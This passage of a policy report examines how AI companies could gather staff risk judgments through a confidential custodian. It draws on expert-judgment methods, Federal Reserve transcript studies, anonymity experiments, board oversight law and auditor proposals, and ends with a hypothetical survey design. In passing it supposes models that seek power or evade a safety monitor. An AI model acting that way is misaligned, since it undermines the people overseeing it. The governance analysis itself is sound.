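The classical model is a closer precedent for confidential attribution than the pre-mortem because it keeps a record of who gave which answer. Cooke and Goossens's principle of scrutability, set out in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, lets peer reviewers examine all of a study's data, including the experts' names and assessments. A reviewer could discover, for example, that the expert with the most weight owned shares in the company under assessment.

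A study can follow this principle without telling the public who said what. It could list the panel's members, print their answers under labels such as "Expert 3," and let only reviewers see which label belongs to whom. This would be confidential attribution, and whoever kept the list matching labels to names would be the custodian.

However, panels are often small. One set of 33 studies had 320 experts, or about ten per panel. A manager who knew the ten members would have a 10% chance of guessing which one was Expert 3. On the illustrative figures, the expected cost would be $40,000, which the hypothetical employee would only just accept. If the study also printed every expert's answers to the test questions, a colleague might remember from a lunch conversation who had predicted 60 missed attacks, and so identify the rest of that person's answers.

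Independence is another difficulty. Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 panels from 17 years of work, all done under contract with clients who reviewed and approved the results. Client approval may cause little trouble when a government wants to know how fast a pollutant spreads. But an AI company that could approve a panel's findings about its own model would have a power much like the company veto over METR's early reviews.

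### Do the weights work?

Over the past three decades, scientists have used the classical model to advise on the Montserrat volcano in the Caribbean. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) also list applications in public health, aviation safety and the earthquake resistance of critical utilities. Wide use shows that clients find the method helpful, but it does not show that the weighted forecasts are more accurate than a simple average.

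To test that, researchers use cross-validation. They set the weights using some of the test questions, say eight out of ten, and judge the weighted forecast on the other two. They repeat this with different splits and average the results. Using the same ten questions for both steps would tend to overstate the method's accuracy, because the weights would already be fitted to those results.

Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for the 33 studies, all conducted after 2006. The 320 experts made 3,777 assessments of test quantities, almost 12 each. Performance-based weights did better than equal weights in most of the studies. According to Cooke and colleagues, the collection had grown to 49 studies by 2019.

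This is better evidence than exists for most ways of combining opinions, although the method's inventor helped to produce it and earlier cross-validation studies did not all agree. The tests are also inherently limited, because they check only whether experts who do well on some test questions do well on others. Clients use panels for questions whose answers they can't look up, so in most studies nobody can check the panel's answers to those questions.

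### Test questions for an unprecedented risk

Test questions differ from the real ones much more for AI catastrophes than for volcanoes. A volcanologist's forecast for Montserrat concerns an unusual event, but scientists have measured the results of many past eruptions. No AI system has killed a large share of humanity, so an analyst can't test employees with questions about earlier cases.

An AI company could still write useful test questions. It might ask how many of the next 200 test runs will trigger a monitor, how the next model will score on a particular evaluation, or how many days outside testers will need to get past a safeguard. Staff who ran a test would have to skip the questions about it, because they would know the answers. Within months, the company could see whether an employee's 90% ranges contain the true answer about 90% of the time.

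They would be less useful for judging whether to believe her when she puts the chance of a disaster at 10%. She might be excellent at predicting test scores because they change steadily from one model to the next, while a disaster could depend on a model behaving in a way that no test had revealed. Someone else might predict test scores badly but understand that possibility better than anyone in the company. Weighting their disaster estimates by their records on test scores would then favor the person who understands the risk less.

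An employee could also answer the test questions honestly to earn a high weight, then exaggerate the danger to delay a release or play it down to protect her shares. This would not lower her calibration score, which depends only on the test questions. A custodian who knew her name could at least ask her to explain the gap between her careful answers about monitors and her figure for a catastrophe.

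A sensible compromise is to use weights only for questions that resemble the test questions, such as how often a monitor will fail over the next six months. For catastrophic risks, the company could publish every estimate with equal weight. The custodian could then describe, in general terms, how the forecasters who gave the highest and lowest estimates had done on questions that could be checked.

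## Evidence on how being identifiable changes what people say

A custodian who tracks forecasters' records has to know their names, and people may answer differently when somebody knows who they are. After American central bankers learned that the public would eventually read what each of them said in meetings, they brought more data and challenged their chair less. In an experiment, students who had cheated were about three times as likely to admit it when their answers were anonymous as when they were confidential.

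### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, meets about eight times a year to set interest rates. It has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional Reserve Banks. Only 12 vote at any one meeting, but all 19 speak.

Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. They later recorded over the tapes but kept typed transcripts, though most members believed that nothing survived once the minutes were out. In October 1993, Fed chair Alan Greenspan disclosed that the transcripts existed, under pressure from House Banking Committee chair Henry Gonzalez. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and in February 1995 it formally applied the same rule to future meetings.

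Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements." Gonzalez wanted videotapes released within as little as 60 days. Several members thought a three-year delay would be enough, according to *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd 2016). The Fed chose five years mainly because Greenspan and others thought this was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend if somebody requested the transcripts under freedom of information law. The real delay can reach six years, because the Fed releases a whole calendar year of transcripts at once.

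According to Todd, members who had not known about the transcripts felt some sense of betrayal. The Fed had kept a record that the speakers thought was gone, and a politician found a reason to ask for it, though no colleague had leaked anything. An employee at an AI company talking to a custodian would want to know about every copy of her answers, including those kept only for convenience.

The discovery gave researchers a rare natural experiment, because the same people had discussed the same subject in the same room, first believing their words were private and then knowing they were not.

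### Fewer objections to Greenspan

At each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, Chair Alan Greenspan proposed a rate and the other members said whether they agreed. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used the transcripts to code what each member said between 1989 and 1997. Her corrected figures show that 11.8% of voters and 19.3% of non-voters disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposed rate; the article originally reported 28% and 34%. The dissent rate in official votes was 7.5%, so some members objected in discussion and then voted with the chair. Meade notes a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in private conference votes and 9% in official decisions.

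Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared the years before and after 1993. They found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. The Fed had always published formal votes, so the transcripts should not have affected them. Meade and Stasavage ran the same analysis on those votes as a check and found no effect.

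The raw counts are less clear-cut. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) takes them from Meade's data, excluding 1993 and non-voting members.

| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions given | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced dissents | 48 (14.8%) | 27 (8.4%) |
| Voiced dissents by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Voiced dissents by presidents | 31 | 22 |
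| Dissents in the formal vote | 35 (10.8%) | 13 (4.1%) |

Over both periods, members voiced dissent 11.6% of the time, which fits Meade's corrected figure but not her original one. Formal dissents, cast in votes that had always been public, fell even more steeply than spoken ones. Economic conditions may explain this, as Meade and Stasavage's statistical analysis implies. Still, the fall in formal dissents makes it hard to attribute the whole fall in spoken dissent to the transcripts.

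Swank and colleagues suspect that the arguments moved elsewhere. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that the governors met on the Monday before each FOMC meeting for "a serious exchange of ideas," while the next day's presentations came prepackaged. The regional presidents did not attend on Mondays. Spoken dissent by governors fell by 71%, compared with 29% for voting presidents, as one would expect if the governors had already argued among themselves. If an AI company published its researchers' opinions by name, the researchers could similarly move their disagreements to unrecorded meetings, and the public record would show more agreement than there was.

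### More numbers and fewer questions

Publicity can also make people work harder. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to measure both this effect and conformity. They trained a topic model, a program that sorts words into themes, on the transcripts of all 149 regular meetings under Greenspan. They compared the four years before the disclosure with the four years after for the 19 members serving at the time.

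A simple before-and-after comparison has weaknesses because the economy changed and, after 1993, the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which might have removed short interjections. So the researchers also compared newcomers with veterans. Editing or a recession should affect both groups, but newcomers have more of a reputation still to make. (A former president of the St. Louis Fed once described the cautious dissenter as a "young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed.") The last column shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. All changes are percentages of the average before the disclosure.

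| Measure | Average change | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements made, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | −1% (not significant) | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, for which members prepare over several weeks, newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, where they had to respond to Greenspan on the spot, they spoke less often and stayed closer to the topics everyone else was discussing. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of these effects, so the newcomers' behavior was probably not already shifting in this way before the actual change.

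The evidence that newcomers withdrew from the debate is stronger than the evidence that they hid their dissent. The 3.5% figure is only about three percentage points. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used a topic model with 70 themes instead of 40, although its size hardly changed. When they compared newcomers and veterans using Meade and Stasavage's measure of spoken dissent, the result was not significant either.

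Hansen and colleagues weighed preparation against conformity by measuring influence. After 1993, the topics newcomers raised at one meeting became better predictors of what Greenspan talked about at the next, by between 1.6% and 12.4% depending on the measure. They concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. This is a reasonable reading, but influence is an odd measure of candor, because a newcomer who reads out well-chosen statistics can give everyone something to discuss while keeping quiet about her main worry.

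### Whether the committee's judgment improved

Less dissent is a loss only if the missing objections had merit. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) examined 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the disclosure, governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time. Afterward, their rate of disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points, and the regional presidents' rate fell by about four.

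They then built a model in which each member has imperfect information, a personal leaning toward higher or lower rates, and a wish to look competent. They estimated that publicity made members more likely, on average, to recommend the right policy, mainly because members suppressed their leanings to seem expert and unbiased. If so, some of the dissent that disappeared came from habit or ideology, and the committee was better off without it.

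This is the best argument in the Fed literature for putting names on opinions, though it depends on a model's inference about what the right policy was. It also treats mistakes in recessions and booms as equally bad. Publicity helped in recessions and did harm in booms, and recessionary conditions were more common in the data. For an AI developer deciding whether to release a model, the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. If a false alarm delays the release by a month and a missed danger kills many people, a rule that improves the average judgment could still be the wrong one.

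The Bank of England found a way to get some of both benefits. Its rate-setters began to spend the first day of a meeting in open debate and the second reading out prepared explanations of their positions. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after an eight-year delay.

The Fed uses confidential attribution as a compromise in its quarterly projections. Each member's interest rate forecast appears as an unlabeled dot on a chart, and the Fed keeps the names confidential for years before publishing them. Readers can see whether one member or seven expect much higher rates than the rest, but they can't tell whether an outlier is the same person as last time, so they can't judge that person's record until the names come out. The transcript studies do not test whether members submit forecasts that differ from what they believe, and it may not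 be hard to match dots to members who give frequent speeches.

### Anonymous and confidential answers

FOMC members always knew that Greenspan could hear them, whereas an employee has to decide whether to trust a custodian. The experiment closest to the employee's situation is discouraging. In *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, Ong and Weiss (2000) gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had independent information about whether 79 of them had cheated. Among the students who had cheated, 74% admitted it under anonymity and 25% under confidentiality. Telling students that a behavior was common or rare made no difference.

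The sample was small, but a gap of 49 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 40 of the 79 had cheated, 20 in each condition, the margin of error would be about 27 points either way. The researchers could also check the answers, so the extra admissions were true.

If AI staff behaved like these students, a confidential survey would badly understate their concern. Suppose eight of 16 employees think a model is too dangerous to release. About six would say so anonymously, and two would say so to a custodian. A board that saw only the confidential result would think few employees held this view.

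Unlike a student who admits to cheating, an employee who gives a risk estimate, such as "I put this at 10%," has done nothing wrong, so her custodian has no reason to punish her. The students may also have suspected that a university researcher would feel obliged to act on what they wrote. But the employee may have far more to lose than a student, and AI workers already report staying quiet in meetings for fear of losing shares or being blacklisted.

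Anonymity can make answers less accurate when people risk nothing by being honest. The British Psychological Society summarized experiments by Lelkes and colleagues in which students could eat M&M's and jelly beans while filling in questionnaires. The students then reported how many they had eaten, and those who answered anonymously were less accurate. It made no difference whether the researchers promised anonymity before or after the students could eat. The researchers were cautious about generalizing and noted that people promised confidentiality in a face-to-face interview might behave differently.

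The two results are compatible. Students who cheated know that they did, but have a motive to hide it. Students who ate some sweets have little reason to hide it, but remembering takes effort. A staff risk survey would include both kinds of question. "Do you think we should release this model?" is more like the question about cheating, and "In how many of your tests did the monitor fail?" is usually more like the one about sweets. Anonymity would probably improve answers to the first kind of question but could worsen answers to the second.

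### Having to give reasons

For decades, psychologists have studied accountability, the expectation that one will have to justify oneself to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and examined when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. People tend to think more carefully if they must explain how they reached a judgment to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they can say it. If they expect to be judged on how things turn out, they tend to become defensive and justify what they have already decided.

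This favors a custodian over an anonymous form, because nobody can ask an anonymous employee to explain herself. It also favors asking for reasons, because an employee who must tell an auditor which tests led her to 10% has to think about those tests and may realize she really means 3% or 30%. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how managers should evaluate staff, experimental research has focused on the benefits of judging people on their process but has blind spots. One danger is that employees learn to write justifications that only look thorough.

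The custodian's own opinions also matter. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could push them toward whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, and did not always lead them to emphasize the most accurate information. The effects differed considerably from those in laboratory studies.

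Something similar may have happened at the Fed. According to Iaryczower and colleagues, regional presidents became more responsive to local unemployment after 1993, leaning toward lower interest rates when unemployment in their districts was well above the national rate. Presidents who expected people at home to read the transcripts had a reason to be seen defending their districts.

An employee at an AI company would likewise adjust her risk estimate to suit her custodian if she could guess what it wanted. She might give a lower estimate to a board committee that had publicly backed a launch, and a higher one to an evaluator known for its concern about catastrophic risk.

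### From central bankers and students to AI staff

The Fed's experience is good evidence against publishing employees' names, even after a long delay. People changed how they spoke even though their words would not be published for five years, and although governors serve terms of up to 14 years and had little reason to fear dismissal for a clumsy remark. Many AI researchers could lose their jobs much more easily, so they could well react more strongly to publicity.

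The Fed evidence is much weaker when applied to custodians. The 1993 disclosure changed what the public would eventually learn, but Greenspan heard every objection both before and after it. Confidential attribution would hide the speaker from her boss, which the Fed never tried. It would also remove much of the public scrutiny that seems to have made newcomers prepare, unless the custodian questioned employees closely enough to replace it. A custodian also can't remove every concern about reputation. If METR were the custodian, a young researcher who hopes to work there might not want to look foolish in front of its staff.

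How much employees would share the students' reluctance depends mostly on whether they believe the custodian's promise. The hypothetical employee from the cost model would speak if her chance of being identified were at most 12.5%. If she is one of 16 people who could have made a statement, her manager already has a 6.25% chance of guessing correctly. She would then keep quiet if she thought there was more than about a 7% chance that the custodian would reveal her name. That is a demanding standard for an institution she may never have dealt with, and a single leak anywhere in the industry could raise her estimate above 7%.

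An AI company could measure the effect on its own staff by randomly assigning half to answer through an anonymous form and half through a custodian. Suppose it surveyed 200 people, 40% of whom privately thought a release too dangerous. If they behaved like the students, about 30% of the anonymous group would say so, compared with 10% of the confidential group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If instead 60% of the worried employees were willing to tell the custodian, the confidential figure would rise to 24%, and a survey of that size could not reliably distinguish the remaining gap from chance.

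## Who should hold the names

Whether an employee gives a custodian her name depends largely on who the custodian is. The table compares how the systems described so far treat the people who speak.

| System | Who knows the name | For how long | Who must reply | What the public sees | Candor and retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February survey | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Nobody | A sentence on the result | Five of 16 first gave a higher-risk answer; no sign of strong pressure |
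| Apollo's talks with OpenAI staff | Apollo and OpenAI | Not disclosed | Nobody | Facts that OpenAI attests to or Apollo can establish | Three dismissed researchers feared a chilling effect |
| SB 53's internal channel | Nobody | Never | The company, every month | Nothing | Retaliation is illegal; effect on candor unknown |
| Aviation reports to NASA | NASA | Until it has processed the report | Nobody | Some reports, without names | Over 2.3 million reports; no known breach |
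| National Intelligence Estimates | The analyst's agency | No fixed limit | Nobody | Usually nothing | Agencies dissent openly; two council leaders lost their posts in 2025 |
| Dissent Channel | Senior officials | No fixed limit | Policy Planning, normally within 60 working days | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | About nine messages a year; a White House threat in 2017 |
| Cooke's expert panels | The analyst and peer reviewers | As long as the data exist | Nobody | Answers, sometimes under labels | Accuracy tested, but not candor |
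| Fed transcripts | Colleagues at once, the public later | Hidden from the public for five to six years | Nobody | The discussion, after the delay | Less spoken dissent, more data |
| Fed rate forecasts | The Fed | Hidden from the public for years | Nobody | Unlabeled dots | Not tested |

NASA's program has the best record of protecting names, and NASA cannot discipline a pilot. Cooke's analysts usually have no power over the careers of the experts they score either. In the Dissent Channel and Anthropic's survey, the names went to people who had that power.

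NASA soon gives up the names, while Cooke keeps them. Risk judgments are closer to Cooke's case, because the forecaster's record matters.

Only the State Department's Dissent Channel and SB 53 require a reply, and neither makes it public. An AI company would benefit from having the names held by a body as separate from the person reporting as NASA is, and from setting a deadline for replies, as the Dissent Channel does.

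### The board and its duty of oversight

Directors can delay a release or replace the chief executive, so they need to hear what staff think. But many directors work part-time and depend on senior managers for information. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives the example of a head of research who plays down a new model's risks because releasing it would help his career.

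Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, gives directors a reason to look for other sources. Under the duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty after a 1996 court decision, a board must try in good faith to set up a system that reports important risks to it, and must respond to clear warnings. If it does neither, shareholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf, but they must show bad faith, not just carelessness. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats a well-known description of such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law."

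They became somewhat easier to bring after a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell, which killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) recounts that the company recalled all of its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to Simpson Thacher (2020), the board had no regular schedule for discussing food safety. Managers received warnings before the outbreak, but the board minutes mentioned none of them, and directors heard favorable news instead.

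A lower court dismissed the shareholders' claim because they had no evidence linking the directors to the outbreak. The Supreme Court reinstated it. If the directors of a company that sells only ice cream never discuss food safety, a court can infer that they are not trying to oversee it.

Shapira (2025) argues in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that directors have strong incentives to stay ignorant of decisions that put profit first. *Marchand* weakens those incentives for "mission critical" risks, because not knowing can now count against a director. Shapira adds that if complaints to an internal hotline never reach the board, a court may infer that the directors did not want to hear them.

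The duty applies much less clearly to a warning from the engineer who puts the chance of disaster at 10% but accepts that the release is lawful. Bubb and Cohen (2026), in *Splitting Caremark’s Atom*, find that courts generally require a violation of law. Even the inattention of Silicon Valley Bank's directors before its collapse falls outside the doctrine's practical reach. Bubb and Cohen propose a separate duty to monitor business and operational risks, which could cover the engineer's warning, but Delaware has not adopted it.

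An AI company's shareholders might get around this problem with SB 53. If most testers had told the board that a published risk rating was misleading, the dispute would be about a possible breach of the statute as well as a gamble. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about self-improving AI, argues that the safety of such systems could plausibly count as mission critical, though no court has said so. It says bad faith is easiest to allege when directors received a specific warning and went ahead without adequate controls.

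This gives directors a reason to act on a warning, but also a reason to avoid receiving it. Suppose a custodian tells them that nine of 14 testers think a risk rating is too low. If the directors question the testers' reasoning, order another test and record why they then approved the release, the record will help them in court. Courts don't demand perfect oversight. In a case described by LexBlog, a judge dismissed a claim because the company had an active audit committee and outside advisors, even if their oversight was flawed.

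But if the directors have already decided to release the model, the same document could become the best evidence against them, so they might prefer a vague oral briefing. As a Delaware judge observed in a case about Walmart, "sophisticated and well-advised individuals do not formally document bad faith decisions." A fixed rule that the board receives a written count before every major release would remove that option, and a missing count would look suspicious.

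The directors can do all this without the names, and they are poorly placed to keep them confidential. The chief executive often sits on the board. Shareholders preparing a lawsuit can also demand company records. In the litigation over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, shareholders obtained 630,000 pages, and in a Facebook case a court ordered directors and top executives to produce private emails. If a director had a list of dissenters in their inbox, the managers it was meant to be kept from could end up seeing it.

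### Internal auditors

An internal audit team checks how well a company manages its risks and reports to the board, not to senior managers. Schuett suggests that such a team could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. His example is an engineer who sees early signs that a model seeks power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could show the auditors confidential test results without sending anything outside the company, which is an advantage after the OpenAI dismissals.

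Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal auditors. The research he cites on the benefits of internal audit comes from other industries and concerns outcomes such as fraud prevention and financial performance. It doesn't show that employees would confide in auditors about a catastrophe.

The team would also be small. Schuett thinks most AI companies could start with a chief audit executive and two full-time staff. Some members might come from the company's research teams and later want to return. They would then work for managers whose critics they could name. Like other employees, they might also own shares in the company.

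*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares in-house teams, outside contractors and a mixture of the two. Employees know the systems and keep sensitive data inside the company, but outsiders may regard their work as "marking one's own homework." Contractors look more independent, but they learn less about how the company works and may have a conflict of interest if they also sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues favor an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists and can withhold the most sensitive material from them.

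That arrangement makes sense for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because a thief could use them to cause enormous harm. For names it should be the other way around. The outside specialists should know who said what, but the chief audit executive should not, because she works alongside the managers staff may fear. She could still check that the staff count reached the board and that someone answered it.

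### Outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify AI companies' safety claims using non-public information, including staff interviews and governance records. It describes four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and the fourth would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

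At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. This is a problem for a custodian if the company also chooses whom the auditors interview, as OpenAI does with Apollo. A survey of 12 employees management considered reliable would be confidential but still misleading.

Money can also compromise an auditor. The authors want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and call for research into payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. But an auditor that takes no fee may still depend on the company for access, as Transluce does on OpenAI.

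Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to boards and executives, and shorter or redacted ones to the public. A custodian would have to make an exception for staff opinions. If the full report attributed an objection to "a researcher on the monitoring team who ran the March tests", executives could identify the researcher without being given a name.

Employees would also want to know what happens to an auditor that leaks. At present it would mainly lose its reputation. The paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and revealing a source would be a good reason to do so. (Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain business from such a system, though they would also have to submit to it.)

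An outside auditor is still the best choice to hold the names. It has no authority over the employee's pay or promotion, and unlike most directors, it has staff who can judge her reasoning. This holds only if the auditor chooses whom to ask, because the company could select agreeable respondents, and if the company cannot veto the count, because it could use a veto to suppress their answers.

### Regulators

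Depending on the law, a regulator may be able to demand documents or punish retaliation. METR can do neither. An employee who believes her company is hiding a crime therefore has good reason to go to a regulator first.

Regulators are less attractive to someone who thinks her colleagues are honest but wrong. If she tells a regulator that she puts the risk at 10%, she might start an investigation of her friends. Pilots had similar misgivings about the FAA in 1975. An official who promises confidentiality also cannot be sure that a successor, or a congressional committee with a subpoena, will respect the promise.

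A regulator could do more good by protecting the custodian. Without needing the names, it could receive the same count as the board and fine any executive who tried to identify the respondents, much as British regulators fined Jes Staley.

### The case for speaking publicly

Safety researchers could instead say what they think under their own names. Company spokespeople responded to Axios's two dozen unnamed sources with general statements, while Anthropic's chief executive replied to Coxon himself. Reporters and legislators can question a named researcher, other experts can challenge her, and she has more reason to get her facts right.

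Silence can mislead people, too. AI companies benefit from employing well-known safety researchers, whose presence suggests that somebody responsible is in charge. A researcher who privately considers the race to build more powerful AI reckless, but gives cheerful interviews about her technical work, adds to that impression. Her colleagues may share her opinion and each assume they are alone, and if she speaks up, the next person will find it easier to do the same.

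A published count can solve part of this problem without requiring anyone to go first. If 50 of 80 researchers say they would support a coordinated slowdown, all 50 learn that they are in the majority. They could not learn that from Coxon's thread, however many people read it. Public declarations also create pressure, and on a team where everyone is expected to take a stand, some people will sign statements stronger than their beliefs.

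The most serious objection to confidentiality is that it lets leaders avoid accountability. Executives could say they have "heard from staff" and carry on as before, while the employees who know how little changed remain unnamed. To prevent this, the chief executive should have to answer each charge publicly, under his own name, by a fixed date, and say what he will change or why he disagrees.

Confidential attribution would not make an unnamed judgment as persuasive as a resignation, and employees should also remain free to speak publicly. If a company required staff to use the confidential channel first, it could use that rule to delay criticism until after a launch.

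### The case for full anonymity

The opposite view is that no custodian is safe. Nobody can leak, subpoena or steal a list that does not exist. The Fed's forgotten transcripts and the students' answers in Ong and Weiss's experiment both support this. An employee at an AI company would have to trust the custodian's future managers and computer security as well as the person who interviews her.

Time makes this worse. Suppose a custodian has a 1% chance each year of leaking its list or having to hand it over. After ten years, the chance of exposure is almost 10%. The hypothetical employee, as one of 16 possible authors, would accept only about 7%, so she would keep quiet unless the custodian promised to destroy the list within six years. (This is somewhat too pessimistic, since she may have left the company by then.)

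A custodian should therefore delete names as soon as it can. But an employee's wording can identify her even without her name, and if she is anonymous even to the custodian, she has nobody to protect her from this. A custodian who knew her situation could warn her before publication that a detail would give her away, or wait until others had said the same thing and combine their answers.

An anonymous form also makes it hard to know whether ten alarming answers came from ten people or from one very upset person. Giving each employee a single-use link would prevent repeat answers but weaken anonymity somewhat, though technical methods can reduce that loss.

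Anonymity is the better choice for asking a large group a simple question, such as asking 500 employees whether they feel able to disagree with their managers. The answers need little explanation, and no single answer matters much. Anonymity is a worse choice for 14 testers whose reasons could stop a release.

### What a name adds to a pseudonym

A pseudonym solves some of these problems, and a secure inbox would let a custodian send an employee written questions. A custodian who knows her name can also interview her. If two testers both write that "the monitor failed," the custodian might learn in ten minutes of conversation that one meant a missed attack and the other a late alert.

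Knowing the reporter's name also lets the custodian check what she had access to. The custodian can compare her account with records of who ran which tests, ideally by asking for the whole team's records so that the request doesn't single her out. The custodian could also learn that she owns many shares, or that she leads a team competing for computers with the model she wants to delay. Such facts don't make her wrong, but they help the custodian decide what to ask.

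Finally, a custodian that knows people's names can hold them responsible for careless or malicious claims. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor failed in 20 of 50 tests, but the logs show four failures. If she misread them, the custodian can correct the number before it reaches the board. If she keeps inventing results, the custodian can leave her claims out of its reports without telling her manager. If the custodian knew her only by a pseudonym, she might return under a new one.

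Managers could abuse this by calling every unwelcome claim malicious and demanding the name. The custodian alone should decide what counts as malice, under rules that staff can read before they speak. A forecast should never count as malicious merely because the event did not happen. If an engineer puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and is exactly right, there will most likely be no disaster.

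## A worked design for a confidential staff risk survey

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a new model in four weeks, and 60 of its employees know the model well enough to judge its dangers. An outside auditor acts as custodian. The company and all the answers below are hypothetical.

### Whom to ask and what to ask

The auditor draws up the list from records of who worked on the model: 25 people who tested it, 20 who built its safeguards and 15 who trained it. Management can point out mistakes but cannot remove names. The auditor also includes anyone management moved off the project in the past three months. The executives who will decide on the release are not on the list, because the board hears from them anyway.

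Everyone gets the same five questions:

1. If the company releases this model on the planned date with the planned safeguards, how likely is it to cause an incident within 12 months that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage?
2. How likely are outside testers to get past the main safeguard within six months?
3. Should the company release the model as planned, release it with changes, or delay it?
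4. Which versions of the model have you used, and for roughly how many hours?
5. What evidence most influenced your answers?

The first question uses the threshold from SB 53. Employees can type any percentage, including 0.01%, whereas Anthropic's February survey grouped all answers below 50% together. The outcome of the second question will be known within months, so the auditor can use it to score forecasters. The fourth follows METR's advice to Anthropic to describe what access respondents had to the model, and for how long. Only the auditor reads the replies to the fifth. The survey is titled "Model risk survey," and the auditor does not tell people which answers would clear the model for release.

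| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor invites all 60 people |
| 5 | The survey closes |
| 6–10 | The auditor calls all 60, including those who did not answer |
| 14 | The board receives the auditor's report |
| 21 | The chief executive replies to the board in writing |
| 28 | The auditor publishes the counts and the reply, and the company may release the model |

Only the auditor may contact employees about their answers. A 15-minute call with each person takes 15 hours in total, which is little time for a decision of this size. Calling only the people with alarming answers would bias the count, as in Anthropic's survey, and any manager who can see their calendars could work out whom to suspect.

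The chief executive's reply has to address each reason in the auditor's report. If the reply is late, the release waits. The company can finish its own testing in the meantime, so the survey need not delay anything. If the auditor hears of a danger that can't wait until day 14, it tells the board immediately, without naming the source.

### What the median hides

Suppose 56 people answer the first question.

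| Estimated chance of a disaster | People |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18 |
| 2% | 21 |
| 5% | 9 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 30% | 1 |
| 40% | 1 |
| No answer | 4 |

A company could truthfully publish only the median, 2%, but that figure would be the same if the three most worried people had said 2%, like many of their colleagues, or 99%. The average of 4.3% is a little more sensitive, since it would fall to 2.7% if those three had said 2%. Still, nobody could tell from the average that three people put the chance of a disaster above one in five.

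The three may be wrong, perhaps because they all misread the same log. But if two of them ran the only test in which the model evaded its monitor, their answers could deserve more weight than the other 53 combined. The board can't find out which is true unless it knows about the three.

The public should see how many people gave an estimate in each of five bands (under 1%, 1% to under 5%, 5% to under 10%, 10% to 20%, and over 20%), the exact question, how many people didn't answer, and how many changed their answers during the calls. The board also gets the individual estimates without names, and the reasons for them in the auditor's words. The auditor should write the board's version assuming that a hostile manager will read it.

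A manager who has the list of 60 and sees that three people answered above 20% can give each person on the list a 5% chance of being one of them. With the illustrative figures used throughout, each person's expected cost is then $20,000. If the auditor adds that all three are testers, the chance for each of the 25 testers rises to 12% and the expected cost to $48,000, just under the hypothetical employee's limit of $50,000. If the auditor instead says that all three are in her team of eight, her expected cost is $150,000, which is well above her limit, and she will regret answering.

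### How averages give people away

Suppose a team of eight gives an average estimate of 10%. One member leaves, the other seven repeat their earlier answers, and the new average is 5%. The eight answers added up to 80 and the seven add up to 35, so the person who left must have said 45%. Anyone with both reports and a staff list can work this out.

The usual remedy is a minimum group size. If the auditor publishes nothing about groups smaller than ten, it withholds both of the team's averages. But if it publishes an average of 4% for all 60 people and 3% for the 52 outside the team, a manager can subtract one total from the other and find that the team's average was 10.5%. The auditor therefore has to withhold one of those figures too. As a result, the board may never learn that the eight people who know a safeguard best are far more worried than everyone else. A minimum size also doesn't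 protect people in a larger group if they all give similar answers. If all 12 members of a group answer above 20%, publishing that fact reveals that each of them did.

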